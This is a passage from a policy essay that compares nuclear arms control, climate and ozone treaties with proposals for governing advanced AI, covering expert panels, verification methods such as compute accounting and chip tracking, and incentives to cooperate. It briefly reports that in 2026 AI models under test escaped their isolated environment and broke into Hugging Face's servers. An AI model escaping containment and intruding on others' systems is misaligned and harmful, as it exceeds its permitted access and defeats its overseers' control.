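Nobody knows whether the trend will last five years, so the five-year figures are not forecasts, but they show why the IPCC's timetable would be far too slow for tracking AI systems. A climate report, by contrast, can be several years old and still give a government a nearly accurate picture. Carbon dioxide concentration rose by only about 5% during the entire sixth assessment, and the IPCC's best estimate in 2021 of the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was 3°C, the same as the American panel's figure in 1979.

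AI reports go out of date much faster. Bengio's writers finished the first *International AI Safety Report* in early December 2024. Later that month, OpenAI announced much stronger test results for a new model, o3, and Bengio had to add a note about them before publication. The AI100 study falls further behind between editions. Its second report came out in September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, and its third, led by Michael Wooldridge of Oxford, appeared on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Stanford midió cinco años de inteligencia artificial* (2026).

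Shorter reports on single events can fill some of the gap. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The UN panel published a brief on the incident about two months later, on 21 September (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026). Guterres endorsed it the same day, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. The panel's first comprehensive report is not due until 2027, according to its July announcement (United Nations, 2026).

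A yearly report is probably often enough for findings that change slowly, such as the lack of a reliable way to control autonomous systems. It is too slow to help a government judge whether a particular model is safe to release. That requires people who can test the model when the decision is made, and no international panel has the access or the staff to do so.

Faster assessment also cannot make up for missing evidence. The UN panel could not draw a firm conclusion about AI's effect on jobs. One American study found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations, while Danish data showed almost no effect. Four months later, the AI100 report put the relative fall in the US at 19%, according to Infobae, but the Danish result still contrasted with it.

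### When experts disagree about the risk

Haas's theory depends on experts sharing beliefs about causes, but AI researchers do not agree on the most serious danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, said AI developers believed the technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Joëlle Barral, a UN panel member who works for Google DeepMind, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful," according to *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* in The Straits Times. Bengio distinguished what scientists know from what they can "plausibly" extrapolate, and said they still disagreed about the extrapolation.

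When experts are divided, a leader can choose the ones who support a decision, and Eisenhower's policy on nuclear testing changed as much with his choice of advisers as with the physics. In June 1957 the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence told him that more tests would produce bombs with very little fallout, which made him doubt the case for a test ban. After the Soviet Union launched the first satellite that October, he appointed a new committee of science advisers, who were more favourable to a ban and thought it could be monitored.

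An assessment panel can make this harder by publishing the disagreement and the reasons for it. The UN panel's mandate includes documenting disputes as well as consensus, and its members did not have to endorse every point in the July report. When they were appointed, Britain's delegate asked them to agree on public rules for handling disagreements.

Governments can also adopt some measures without settling the dispute. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would cost 2,000 times as much as the safeguard. The safeguard is worth its cost if the chance of disaster is above 0.5%, so an expert who puts the risk at 1% and one who puts it at 20% should both support it. They would still disagree about stopping AI development altogether, because that would cost far more.

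The test-ban negotiators tried something similar in February 1960, when their scientists could not agree on how well they could detect small underground explosions. The United States proposed banning underground tests above a seismic magnitude of 4.75, which both sides thought they could monitor, and doing joint research on smaller ones. In March the Soviet Union accepted the idea, provided that everyone also suspended the smaller tests during the research. Eisenhower and Khrushchev were due to discuss the remaining differences in Paris that May, but the summit collapsed after the Soviet Union shot down an American spy plane.

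## How compliance is checked

Verification means gathering evidence that a party is keeping an agreement. In nuclear talks, whether verification was possible often determined which agreements were worth discussing. In 1960, the United States proposed a limit on underground tests that depended on what seismographs could detect. For decades, nuclear negotiators similarly restricted activities that each side could observe from outside, and postponed restrictions on the rest until instruments improved or a government let inspectors in.

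Governments sometimes signed treaties without any way to check compliance. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but provides for no inspections. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the Soviet Union kept developing these weapons in secret until defectors exposed the program. The United States risked little by signing because it had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969 and thought them of little military use, whereas both superpowers considered missiles militarily important.

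### Earthquakes, explosions and the test ban

The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the places where explosions were easiest to detect. In 1949, an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb within days of the test. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first two satellites for detecting explosions in space.

Underground explosions are harder to identify. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other. The sliding puts more of its energy into slow waves that travel along the surface, so seismologists compare these with the faster waves that pass through the Earth's interior. In small events, the surface waves disappear into background noise and the comparison fails.

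In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop underground tests above 150 kilotons, ten times the size of the Hiroshima bomb. They then argued for more than a decade about whether the Soviet Union was complying. Seismologists estimate a bomb's size from the magnitude of its seismic signal, but the local rock affects that magnitude. Hot rock deep beneath the American site in Nevada absorbs much of the signal, whereas the old, hard rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan transmits it well. A Soviet explosion therefore registered at least 0.3 magnitude units higher than an American one of the same size. A difference of 0.3 corresponds to a factor of about 2.5 in size, so an analyst using the Nevada figures would have mistaken a legal 150-kiloton test for one of about 375 kilotons.

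Ronald Reagan's government accused Moscow of likely violations of the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, while many seismologists thought the rock at the Soviet test site explained the seismic readings. The two sides needed access to each other's test sites to resolve this. In 1986, American scientists working with a private environmental group set up seismometers near the Soviet site, and in 1988 each government measured an explosion at the other's site. The treaty took effect in December 1990, sixteen years after the two countries signed it.

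Monitoring has since improved enough to answer most of the technical objections raised in 1963. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests provides for a network of 337 stations and laboratories. In 2006, when it was little more than half built, the network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than one kiloton. Better instruments made it possible to check a complete ban, but they did not make governments want one. The US Senate had already rejected the treaty in 1999.

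### Satellites and the SALT limits

In August 1960 an American satellite returned film covering more Soviet territory than all the earlier spy-plane flights combined. By September 1961 these photographs had helped cut the official American estimate of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25; some officials had feared until then that there were hundreds.

SALT I capped launchers because satellites could count them. Missile silos took many months to build in the open, and new submarines eventually had to leave their shipyards. Satellites could not show how many spare missiles were in storage or how many warheads were under a nose cone. In 1970 the United States offered to ban multiple warheads if inspectors could visit missile sites. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on producing them, which nobody could have checked, and left itself free to test them. Each side probably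 expected the other to refuse. SALT I left warheads out partly because they were hard to count, but also because both militaries wanted to keep multiple warheads.

SALT II partly solved this problem by counting every missile of a given type as having multiple warheads if either side had ever tested that type with them. Each side could observe the other's flight tests, so neither had to look inside deployed missiles to apply the rule.

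In 1983 American analysts also used satellites to detect a serious violation of the ABM Treaty, a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed such radars only on a country's borders, facing outwards, because one in the interior could help to direct missile defences. The Soviet government denied the violation for six years before admitting it in 1989.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

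Satellites alone could not verify compliance with the INF Treaty, because the missiles it banned were mobile and could fit inside a shed. The banned Soviet SS-20 also had a first stage that looked much like that of the SS-25, a legal, longer-range missile that the Votkinsk factory was still making. American inspectors at the factory gate checked that no SS-20 left declared as an SS-25.

Banning the whole class of missiles made the inspectors' job easier, because finding a single missile would prove a violation. With a cap of 100, they would have to find and count every missile to know whether there were 101. The two governments also exchanged lists of their missiles and sites, which inspectors checked before watching the missiles being destroyed.

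*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) credits new ways of verifying missiles with making the INF Treaty possible. That seems only partly right, because most of the inspectors' methods were simple, and the larger change was that the Soviet government agreed to let them in. American officials then became less keen on the intrusive inspections they had demanded for years. In 1987 the United States dropped its demand for the right to visit any suspicious site, partly because Soviet inspectors would have had the same right in American factories and intelligence facilities.

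Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001, thirteen years before the United States accused Russia, in 2014, of testing a banned cruise missile. Inspections also ended late in the life of New START, when Russia stopped allowing them in August 2022. Wasil and colleagues note that both countries promised to stay within the treaty's limits but had become less able to confirm compliance.

### Accounting for nuclear material

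IAEA safeguards resemble a financial audit. The operator of a plant measures its nuclear material, inspectors check some of the measurements, and together these produce a balance:

*unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

A plant that starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 8,000 kg and ships 7,900 kg should end with 600 kg. If it ends with 560 kg, 40 kg is unaccounted for. The IAEA compares this with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a country would need to make one bomb, allowing for waste. For plutonium this is 8 kg, so 40 kg could make about five bombs.

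Plutonium that appears to be missing may not be. A plant that extracts plutonium handles it in solutions, scrap and residues stuck in pipes, which nobody can measure exactly. If the plant handles 8,000 kg a year with a measurement error of 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. A 40 kg shortfall is well within that range, so inspectors could not tell whether it was theft or error. A balance of zero would not rule out theft either.

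More frequent balances help somewhat. The same plant handles about 667 kg a month, so a 1% error is just under 7 kg. If the monthly errors were random, they would partly cancel out and come to about 23 kg over a year. But a scale that reads slightly high will do so every month, and its errors will add up to 80 kg again.

In 2003 Japan reported a shortfall of 206 kg of plutonium at its Tokai plant, about 3% of the amount the plant had handled over 25 years. Officials later attributed most of the difference to waste and to overestimates of the plutonium in incoming fuel. At such plants, the IAEA supplements its plutonium accounting with seals, cameras and frequent visits. Its job is much easier at ordinary power reactors, where the fuel comes in sealed assemblies that inspectors can count.

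### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Accounting of this kind covers only the material a government declares. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, south of Baghdad, and found no material missing. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere in the country. They found a secret weapons programme with thousands of workers, some of them in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had never entered.

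Iraq was enriching uranium in large electromagnetic machines, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then abandoned as inefficient. A defector helped reveal the programme. When inspectors tried to enter a military base in June 1991, they saw trucks leaving with the equipment, and Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The programme had not yet produced enough material for a bomb, but might have done so within a few years.

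The IAEA's board responded in May 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that each country can choose to adopt. Those that do must declare uranium mines, nuclear research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors can visit many of these places with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already on the site. They can also wipe surfaces with cloth and test the dust for traces of enriched uranium. The agency can use this evidence to look for undeclared activity as well as missing material.

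More than 140 countries have adopted the protocol, but it took six years to negotiate and remains optional. Wasil and colleagues describe how an opposition group, not the IAEA, publicly exposed Iran's secret facilities in 2002. The new methods proved useful once inspectors knew where to look. In 2003 inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in an Iranian workshop, even though the authorities had renovated it before allowing sampling.

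### How governments count emissions

Governments calculate most of their national emissions instead of measuring them. Officials multiply the amount of an activity by an emission factor, the average amount of gas released by each unit of that activity. Burning a tonne of typical hard coal releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so a country that burns 10 million tonnes reports about 24 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. For methane from cattle, officials multiply the number of animals by an average amount per animal.

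Multiplying fuel use by an emission factor works fairly well for fossil fuels, because companies and tax offices keep records of what they sell. Countries with good statistics know their carbon dioxide emissions from fuel to within about 5%. But either number can be wrong. In 2015 China raised its official figures for coal use by as much as 17% for some years, adding about 600 million tonnes of coal for 2012 alone. In the same year Zhu Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that Chinese coal had an emission factor about 40% below the international default, and they put China's 2013 emissions 14% below a leading earlier estimate.

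Governments have also argued about who may check these figures. At Copenhagen, the United States wanted outsiders to review China's progress, but China would accept only "international consultations and analysis" that respected its sovereignty. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules go further, requiring all countries to use the IPCC's 2006 methods, though a developing country that lacks the capacity can report three gases instead of seven.

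The outside reviewers can question a country's methods and data but do not take their own measurements, and the committee that handles missing reports cannot impose penalties. Still, the rules were an improvement for developing countries. By the end of 2019, China had submitted inventories for only five of the years since 1990. Rich countries' reporting depends on continued political support, too. In April 2025 the United States missed the deadline for its annual inventory, although government staff had prepared one.

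### What satellites found

Satellites have been most useful for tracking methane, the main component of natural gas. Methane absorbs particular wavelengths of sunlight, so an instrument in orbit can measure how much of it is in the air below. Analysts then use wind data to work out how fast a site or region is emitting it. Carbon dioxide emissions are harder to measure because even a large power station adds only slightly to the amount already in the air, and plants constantly absorb and release the gas.

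The first large surveys found much more methane than inventories showed. In 2020 Yuzhong Zhang and colleagues estimated that the Permian Basin, the largest American oil field, was leaking 2.7 million tonnes a year, or 3.7% of the gas extracted there, more than twice the estimate based on inventory methods. In 2022 Thomas Lauvaux and colleagues reported about 1,800 very large plumes in two years of satellite data. Those from oil and gas came to about 8 million tonnes a year, roughly a tenth of the industry's estimated emissions. Most national inventories left them out because they rely on emission factors, which describe equipment working normally.

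Finding a methane leak does not mean anyone will fix it. The UN Environment Programme sends satellite alerts about leaks to governments and companies. In 2025 it reported that they had replied to 12% of the alerts, up from 1% a year earlier.

Air samples had more effect under the ozone treaty, which bans certain chemicals outright. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012. Researchers used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government closed illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply.

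The methane findings show that reports alone are not enough to check compliance. But governments could already check carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels reasonably well when they met in Kyoto, so poor measurement does not explain why the largest emitters refused binding limits. The difficulty of verification held back nuclear agreements much more than climate ones.

### What inspectors could count in AI

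Advanced AI depends on compute, the specialised chips and processing power used to train and run models. A United Nations brief on verifying frontier AI (2025) describes compute as something that can be detected, withheld and measured, unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. Large data centres can be detected because they are big, have heavy cooling equipment and use as much electricity as a town.

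The chips also come from very few companies. Each item that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024). Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. In principle, an inspector could follow each chip from the factory to a known data centre.

Nobody has located all the advanced AI chips already sold. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but had linked only about 15% of the total to specific buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses these figures to argue that hidden chips are the weakest point of any agreement. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but small ones look like ordinary buildings. As in Iraq, careful inspections of declared sites would not reveal a secret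 site elsewhere.

The operations in a large training run can also be counted, at least roughly, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of their capacity used, and the length of the run. Ten thousand chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose systemic risks.

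Researchers propose checking declared data centres through "compute accounting", in which the operator shows that known, permitted work used nearly all the available chip time. Inspectors can count chips exactly, as they count sealed fuel assemblies, but accounting for the chips' use is more like measuring dissolved plutonium, which involves some error. A site with 100,000 chips has 876 million chip-hours a year. If inspectors can account for 99% of them, the remaining 1% is enough for 1.3 × 10^25 operations at the same speed and rate of use. That is above the European threshold and more than half of what Belfield says GPT-4 needed.

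The compute needed to build a model of a given capability is also shrinking as algorithms improve, whereas eight kilograms of plutonium will always be roughly enough for a bomb. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. If that continued for four years, developers would need only a sixty-fourth as much.

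*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an expert panel regularly lower the compute threshold, based on tests of what models can do. But a lower threshold covers more sites, including smaller ones that are harder to find. There is also little agreement yet on where to set the first threshold. In Koopmanschap and Barten's survey, four proposals set a maximum for training, and those limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

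Inspectors could not count algorithms or track every copy of a finished model, because a new method can spread in a conversation and a model is a set of files that can be copied. Running a copied model for millions of users still takes many chips, but a small group can do damage with far fewer.

### The verification proposals and their timetables

Most proposals combine several methods, so that a state that evades one can still be caught by another. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) builds on the IAEA's approach and proposes six layers of checks on both declared and undeclared computing. One layer uses security features built into the chips. Two use separate devices to record either the data passing between chips or physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies.

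The layers that rely on people need little new technology, but nobody knows how well they would work against a government determined to cheat. According to Baker and colleagues, the technical layers could give stronger evidence but can probably be circumvented until researchers solve many open problems.

Governments also want to protect military and commercial secrets. *Confidential computing*, a security feature of recent Nvidia chips, lets one party run an agreed program on another's data and see only the result. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, describes a trial in which the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used such methods to run tests without revealing their private data to each other. He thinks these methods are good enough for commercial models, but would not trust them against a determined great power. For state secrets, he proposes a neutral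 data centre that both sides secure and oversee.

These are the main estimates of how long each method would take to prepare.

| Method or rule | Time needed before use | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors who count chips and install cameras | None, if governments grant access | Scher and Thiergart |
| Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Relatively little | Baker and colleagues |
| Confidential checks on commercial models | None | Harack |
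| One type of secure device, added to existing chips | Under two years to design and test | Scher and Thiergart |
| Checks on data-centre computing that protect state secrets | A few years; achievable within five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons | Still limited after five years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |

Scher and Thiergart made their estimates in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (November 2024). Almost a year and a half later, a survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), still listed this kind of device as needing research and development. It also listed on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how a company trained a model in that category. The estimates may still be right about how long the work takes, since they did not specify when serious work would begin.

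In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, the hardware firm amodo describes a pilot system it is building on a rack of Nvidia chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's traffic in a form both sides could trust, but the design is only schematic so far.

### Whether the technology is ready enough

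Interest in these tools grew in 2026 after AI systems escaped their developers' control. Fortune (2026) reported on a letter that called for internationally coordinated tools, and cited experts who say no company can credibly slow down alone. Sceptics reply that an agreement is unworkable for now because governments would refuse any monitoring that might leak their secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that the technology is not the obstacle.

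The two sides mostly mean different kinds of monitoring. Governments could check a strict agreement soon if they accepted intrusive methods. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) concedes that verification technology is immature and concludes that inspectors would probably have to stay on site permanently, or owners would have to switch their chips off. Scher and Thiergart likewise think physical access can often replace missing technology. The sceptics are right that the less intrusive methods, which militaries and companies might tolerate, do not yet work well enough.

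Nuclear negotiators faced much the same choice over on-site inspections in 1963. Better methods of discreet verification would reduce how much access governments have to grant. They would be worth developing even before the terms of an AI agreement are known, because most possible agreements would require checking where chips are and how they are being used.

Export controls offer one place to practise checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what, and suggests that the same methods could later support an international agreement. But Chinese officials may not trust tools that Washington developed to keep chips away from China, and American officials would have similar doubts about Chinese tools.

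Joint development might avoid this problem. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with American and Chinese authors, discusses how the two countries could advance research on methods that both would trust. The closest nuclear example is from 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union each brought their own instruments to the other's test site, measured an explosion there and compared the results.

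## How incentives to cooperate differed

Better verification helps only if governments want an agreement, and nuclear weapons gave them stronger reasons to want one than climate change did. By the late 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other. Each gained a lot from any limit its rival accepted, and each could respond to a violation by building more weapons.

Nearly 200 states share one atmosphere, and each has an incentive to free ride on the others' emissions cuts. If one state punishes a polluter by emitting more itself, the extra warming harms every state, including those that kept their promises.

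### A treaty that no member would leave

The economist Scott Barrett modeled this problem in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994). His model starts from the fact that no outside authority can enforce a treaty between states, so a treaty lasts only if its members do better inside it than outside. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works through a simple version with identical states.

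Suppose cutting one unit of emissions costs a state *c* and gives every state, including itself, a benefit *b*. If *b* is smaller than *c*, no state will cut alone. A group of *k* states negotiating together will cut if each member's benefit, *k* × *b*, covers its cost. The stable group is the smallest whole number of states at or above *c*/*b*. (If *c*/*b* is itself a whole number, members of a group that size only break even, and Barrett's formula adds one more.)

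With 100 states, a cost of 10 and a benefit of 3, *c*/*b* is 3.33, so four states cut.

| States that cut | Payoff to each state that cuts | Payoff to each state that does not | World total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n/a | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 | 870 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 1,160 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 1,450 |
| 100 | 290 | n/a | 29,000 |

If one of the four states left, the other three would each lose 1 by continuing to cut emissions, so they would stop, and the state that left would get 0 instead of 2. All four therefore stay. A fifth state's payoff would fall from 12 to 5 if it joined, so it stays out. As a result, four states cut emissions, 96 free ride, and the world gets 4% of what full cooperation would bring.

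The 100 states can't prevent cheating by all agreeing to cut emissions and threatening to stop if anyone cheats, because the threat isn't believable. After one state cheats, each of the other 99 still gets 287 if they all keep cutting and nothing if they all stop. They would rather overlook the cheating, and the cheat knows it. The threat is believable only in a group so small that losing one member makes the effort worthless to the rest.

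If the benefit is only 0.11, 91 states join, but even full cooperation would gain the world only 100 in total. Barrett concludes that states can sustain the widest cooperation when there is least to gain from it. Assuming that governments always obey the treaties they sign hardly changes this result, because the difficulty is getting them to sign. The Paris Agreement fits the pattern well, since nearly every state joined a treaty that let it choose its own target.

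Two states can always sustain full cooperation in this model, which helps to explain why the superpowers could limit their missiles, but not why they took 27 years to do it. The model assumes that states know what they stand to gain and do not mind their partners gaining too, whereas the superpowers often counted each other's gains as their own losses.

### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 looks like an exception to Barrett's pessimism, because almost every state joined it and it required deep cuts in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans because they are not flammable or toxic.

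In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy ozone. The ozone layer blocks most of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. According to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), American shoppers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, even though DuPont, the largest CFC producer, called the theory speculative. The US government banned most CFC aerosols in 1978.

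European governments did not follow the American ban on CFC aerosols. Britain was especially reluctant because its chemical company ICI exported CFCs. American support for controls also weakened for a while. In 1982, members of the US delegation said they would not have banned aerosols if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. When the United States began to support international controls in 1983, it asked other countries to adopt the aerosol ban it already had, which would cost Americans almost nothing.

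In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and further talks but set no limits. Two months later, British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40% since 1957. Firm proof that CFCs had caused this "ozone hole" came only after the Montreal conference, but the discovery made the danger easy to picture.

DuPont came out in favour of international limits on CFCs in 1986. Its chemists had made progress on substitutes, and a worldwide limit would create a worldwide market for them. It would also stop foreign producers from taking over the business DuPont gave up. In the Reagan administration, budget officials resisted strict controls until a study by the president's economic advisers found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost.

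At Montreal, the Americans wanted a 95% cut in CFCs and the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998 and a freeze on halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers. Twenty-four countries and the European Community signed the treaty on 16 September 1987, and it took effect on 1 January 1989. *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* calls this speed remarkable because CFCs were essential to American industries worth more than $350 billion in today's money.

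The Montreal Protocol used trade restrictions to deter free riding. Members had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later also products that contained them, such as refrigerators. As more countries joined, those outside lost more of their export market. Barrett considers these restrictions the crucial difference from the Kyoto Protocol, which had no comparable way to deter free riders. The restrictions also discouraged companies from moving CFC production to countries outside the treaty.

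Poorer countries needed a different incentive. India and China pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had produced over 90% of its CFCs. The Montreal Protocol let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before cutting it, but neither India nor China signed. In London in 1990, the richer members created a fund to pay for developing countries to switch to other chemicals. They promised $160 million over three years and another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

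Cheaper and better substitutes let governments tighten the limits. In London, governments agreed to end CFC production in rich countries by 2000, and two years later they brought the deadline forward to 1996. By then even ICI saw a commercial opportunity in the replacements. Scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

Governments agreed to their first limit on CFCs thirteen years after the 1974 paper and brought it into force after fifteen. The limit covered the largest producers from the start. The superpowers took almost twice as long to limit their missiles.

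### What Washington expected to gain

*On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* argues that ozone was an easier problem than it first appears. Scientists agreed on the cause, people feared skin cancer, and most countries expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Sunstein gives figures for these costs and benefits, using official American estimates for the Montreal Protocol and a study by Nordhaus and fellow economist Joseph Boyer for the Kyoto Protocol.

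| Policy | Benefit to the US | Cost to the US | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal (billions of 1985 dollars)** | | | |
| All parties comply | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |
| US acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| **Kyoto (billions of 1990 dollars)** | | | |
| All parties comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| US acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

In Barrett's analysis, the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so it had no reason to free ride. It still wanted a treaty because officials expected other countries' emissions to grow. They estimated that by 2100 the ozone layer would shrink by 50% without controls, by 49% if the United States acted alone, and by about 1% with the treaty.

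The United States would have gained less than four cents for each dollar it spent on the Kyoto Protocol. Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100, because it did not limit developing countries' emissions. Worldwide, the Montreal Protocol produced a net gain of about $900 billion by 2060, while Kyoto produced a net loss of about $120 billion to $240 billion.

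Daniel Magraw, commenting on Sunstein's 2008 version, objected that the comparison plays down important differences between the two problems and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The Kyoto figures were uncertain, with Nordhaus and Boyer's estimates of the American cost ranging from $91 billion to $852 billion, depending on how freely countries could trade emission allowances. The studies also treated future effects differently. The Montreal estimate counted cancer deaths as late as 2165 and discounted them only lightly, which made the benefits look large.

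Even so, the American benefits of Montreal could have been a hundred times smaller and still have exceeded the costs. No plausible correction to the figures would make Kyoto look as favorable to the United States. Sunstein claims only that the figures show how officials saw the two treaties at the time, but that is enough to explain why the Senate approved Montreal and rejected Kyoto in advance.

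His argument works less well for Europe. Germany and Britain accepted Kyoto targets that looked ambitious, but their emissions were already falling for other reasons. Other European governments took on real costs for a small share of the benefit, so they must have had motives besides national gain, perhaps including the hope that Kyoto would lead to something larger.

### Experiments with a known and an unknown danger point

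Each country could have a stronger reason to cut emissions if everyone knew the point at which climate disaster would begin. Barrett (2012), in *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, predicted that treaties could then coordinate countries' efforts quite easily, provided that avoiding the disaster was worth much more than it cost. If that point were uncertain, coordination would usually collapse.

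Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the prediction on 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany. The students played in groups of ten, and each player lost €15 if the group bought too few poker chips. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and another ten at €1 each, and every chip bought earned each member of the group €0.05. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, neither of which was binding.

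When everyone knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight groups out of ten avoided the loss. All ten did so when the loss was uncertain, at somewhere between €10 and €20. But when the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200, groups bought only 77 on average. Ten more groups were uncertain about both the loss and the number of chips, and did no better. These players proposed higher targets than those who knew how many chips were needed, but most gave less than they had pledged.

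Suppose a group needs exactly 150 chips to avoid disaster and is about to buy 150. A player who holds back one expensive chip saves €1 and loses €15. If the threshold could instead lie anywhere between 100 and 200, that chip reduces the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Its buyer gets €0.15 in avoided losses plus the usual €0.05, but the chip costs €1. The ten players together would gain €2 from it, but no single player would gain enough to justify buying it.

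By the same arithmetic, buying the last expensive chips pays only if the range of uncertainty is narrower than about 16 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges, each with ten groups, in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*.

| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
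| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed close to where the theory predicted. The results for 150 and for 100–200 match those in the 2012 paper, so both papers probably report the same groups.

Real governments would learn about a danger point gradually. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested the effect of such learning in a similar game, which 240 people played in groups of six over ten rounds. At first, players knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and others that it lay between $108 and $132. Only the narrower range improved cooperation, and not reliably.

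All the players in these games faced the same loss, whereas climate change will hurt some countries much more than others. But the experiments show that people can agree on a danger and a shared goal and still fail to act because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Climate negotiators are in a similar position. They have adopted temperature limits of 2°C and 1.5°C, but scientists cannot tell them that disaster begins at either figure.

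### What cheaper solar power and batteries changed

Kyoto's negotiators assumed clean energy would stay expensive. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, the average cost of electricity from new large solar plants fell from about 42 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to about 4 cents in 2024. The price of battery packs fell from more than $1,000 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2010 to little more than $100 by 2025.

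Government subsidies drove much of the early decline in solar panel prices. From 2000, Germany guaranteed producers of solar electricity a high price for twenty years, and Chinese factories expanded to meet the demand for panels. Panels have become roughly a fifth cheaper with each doubling of total production, so German electricity customers were in effect paying to make them cheaper for everyone else. This was the opposite of free riding, though German politicians also hoped to build an export industry.

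In Barrett's model, cheaper technology does little to help a treaty, and if costs fall far enough, states no longer need one. If the benefit stays at 3 and the cost of cutting emissions falls from 10 to 4, the stable group shrinks from four states to two, because fewer members are needed to make cutting worthwhile. If the cost falls below 3, every state cuts emissions without a treaty.

Something similar has happened in electricity. Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of solar panels in 2024, mainly because grid power was expensive and unreliable. No climate agreement required these imports. Chinese panel and battery makers now want to sell to other countries, much as DuPont wanted a market for its CFC substitutes.

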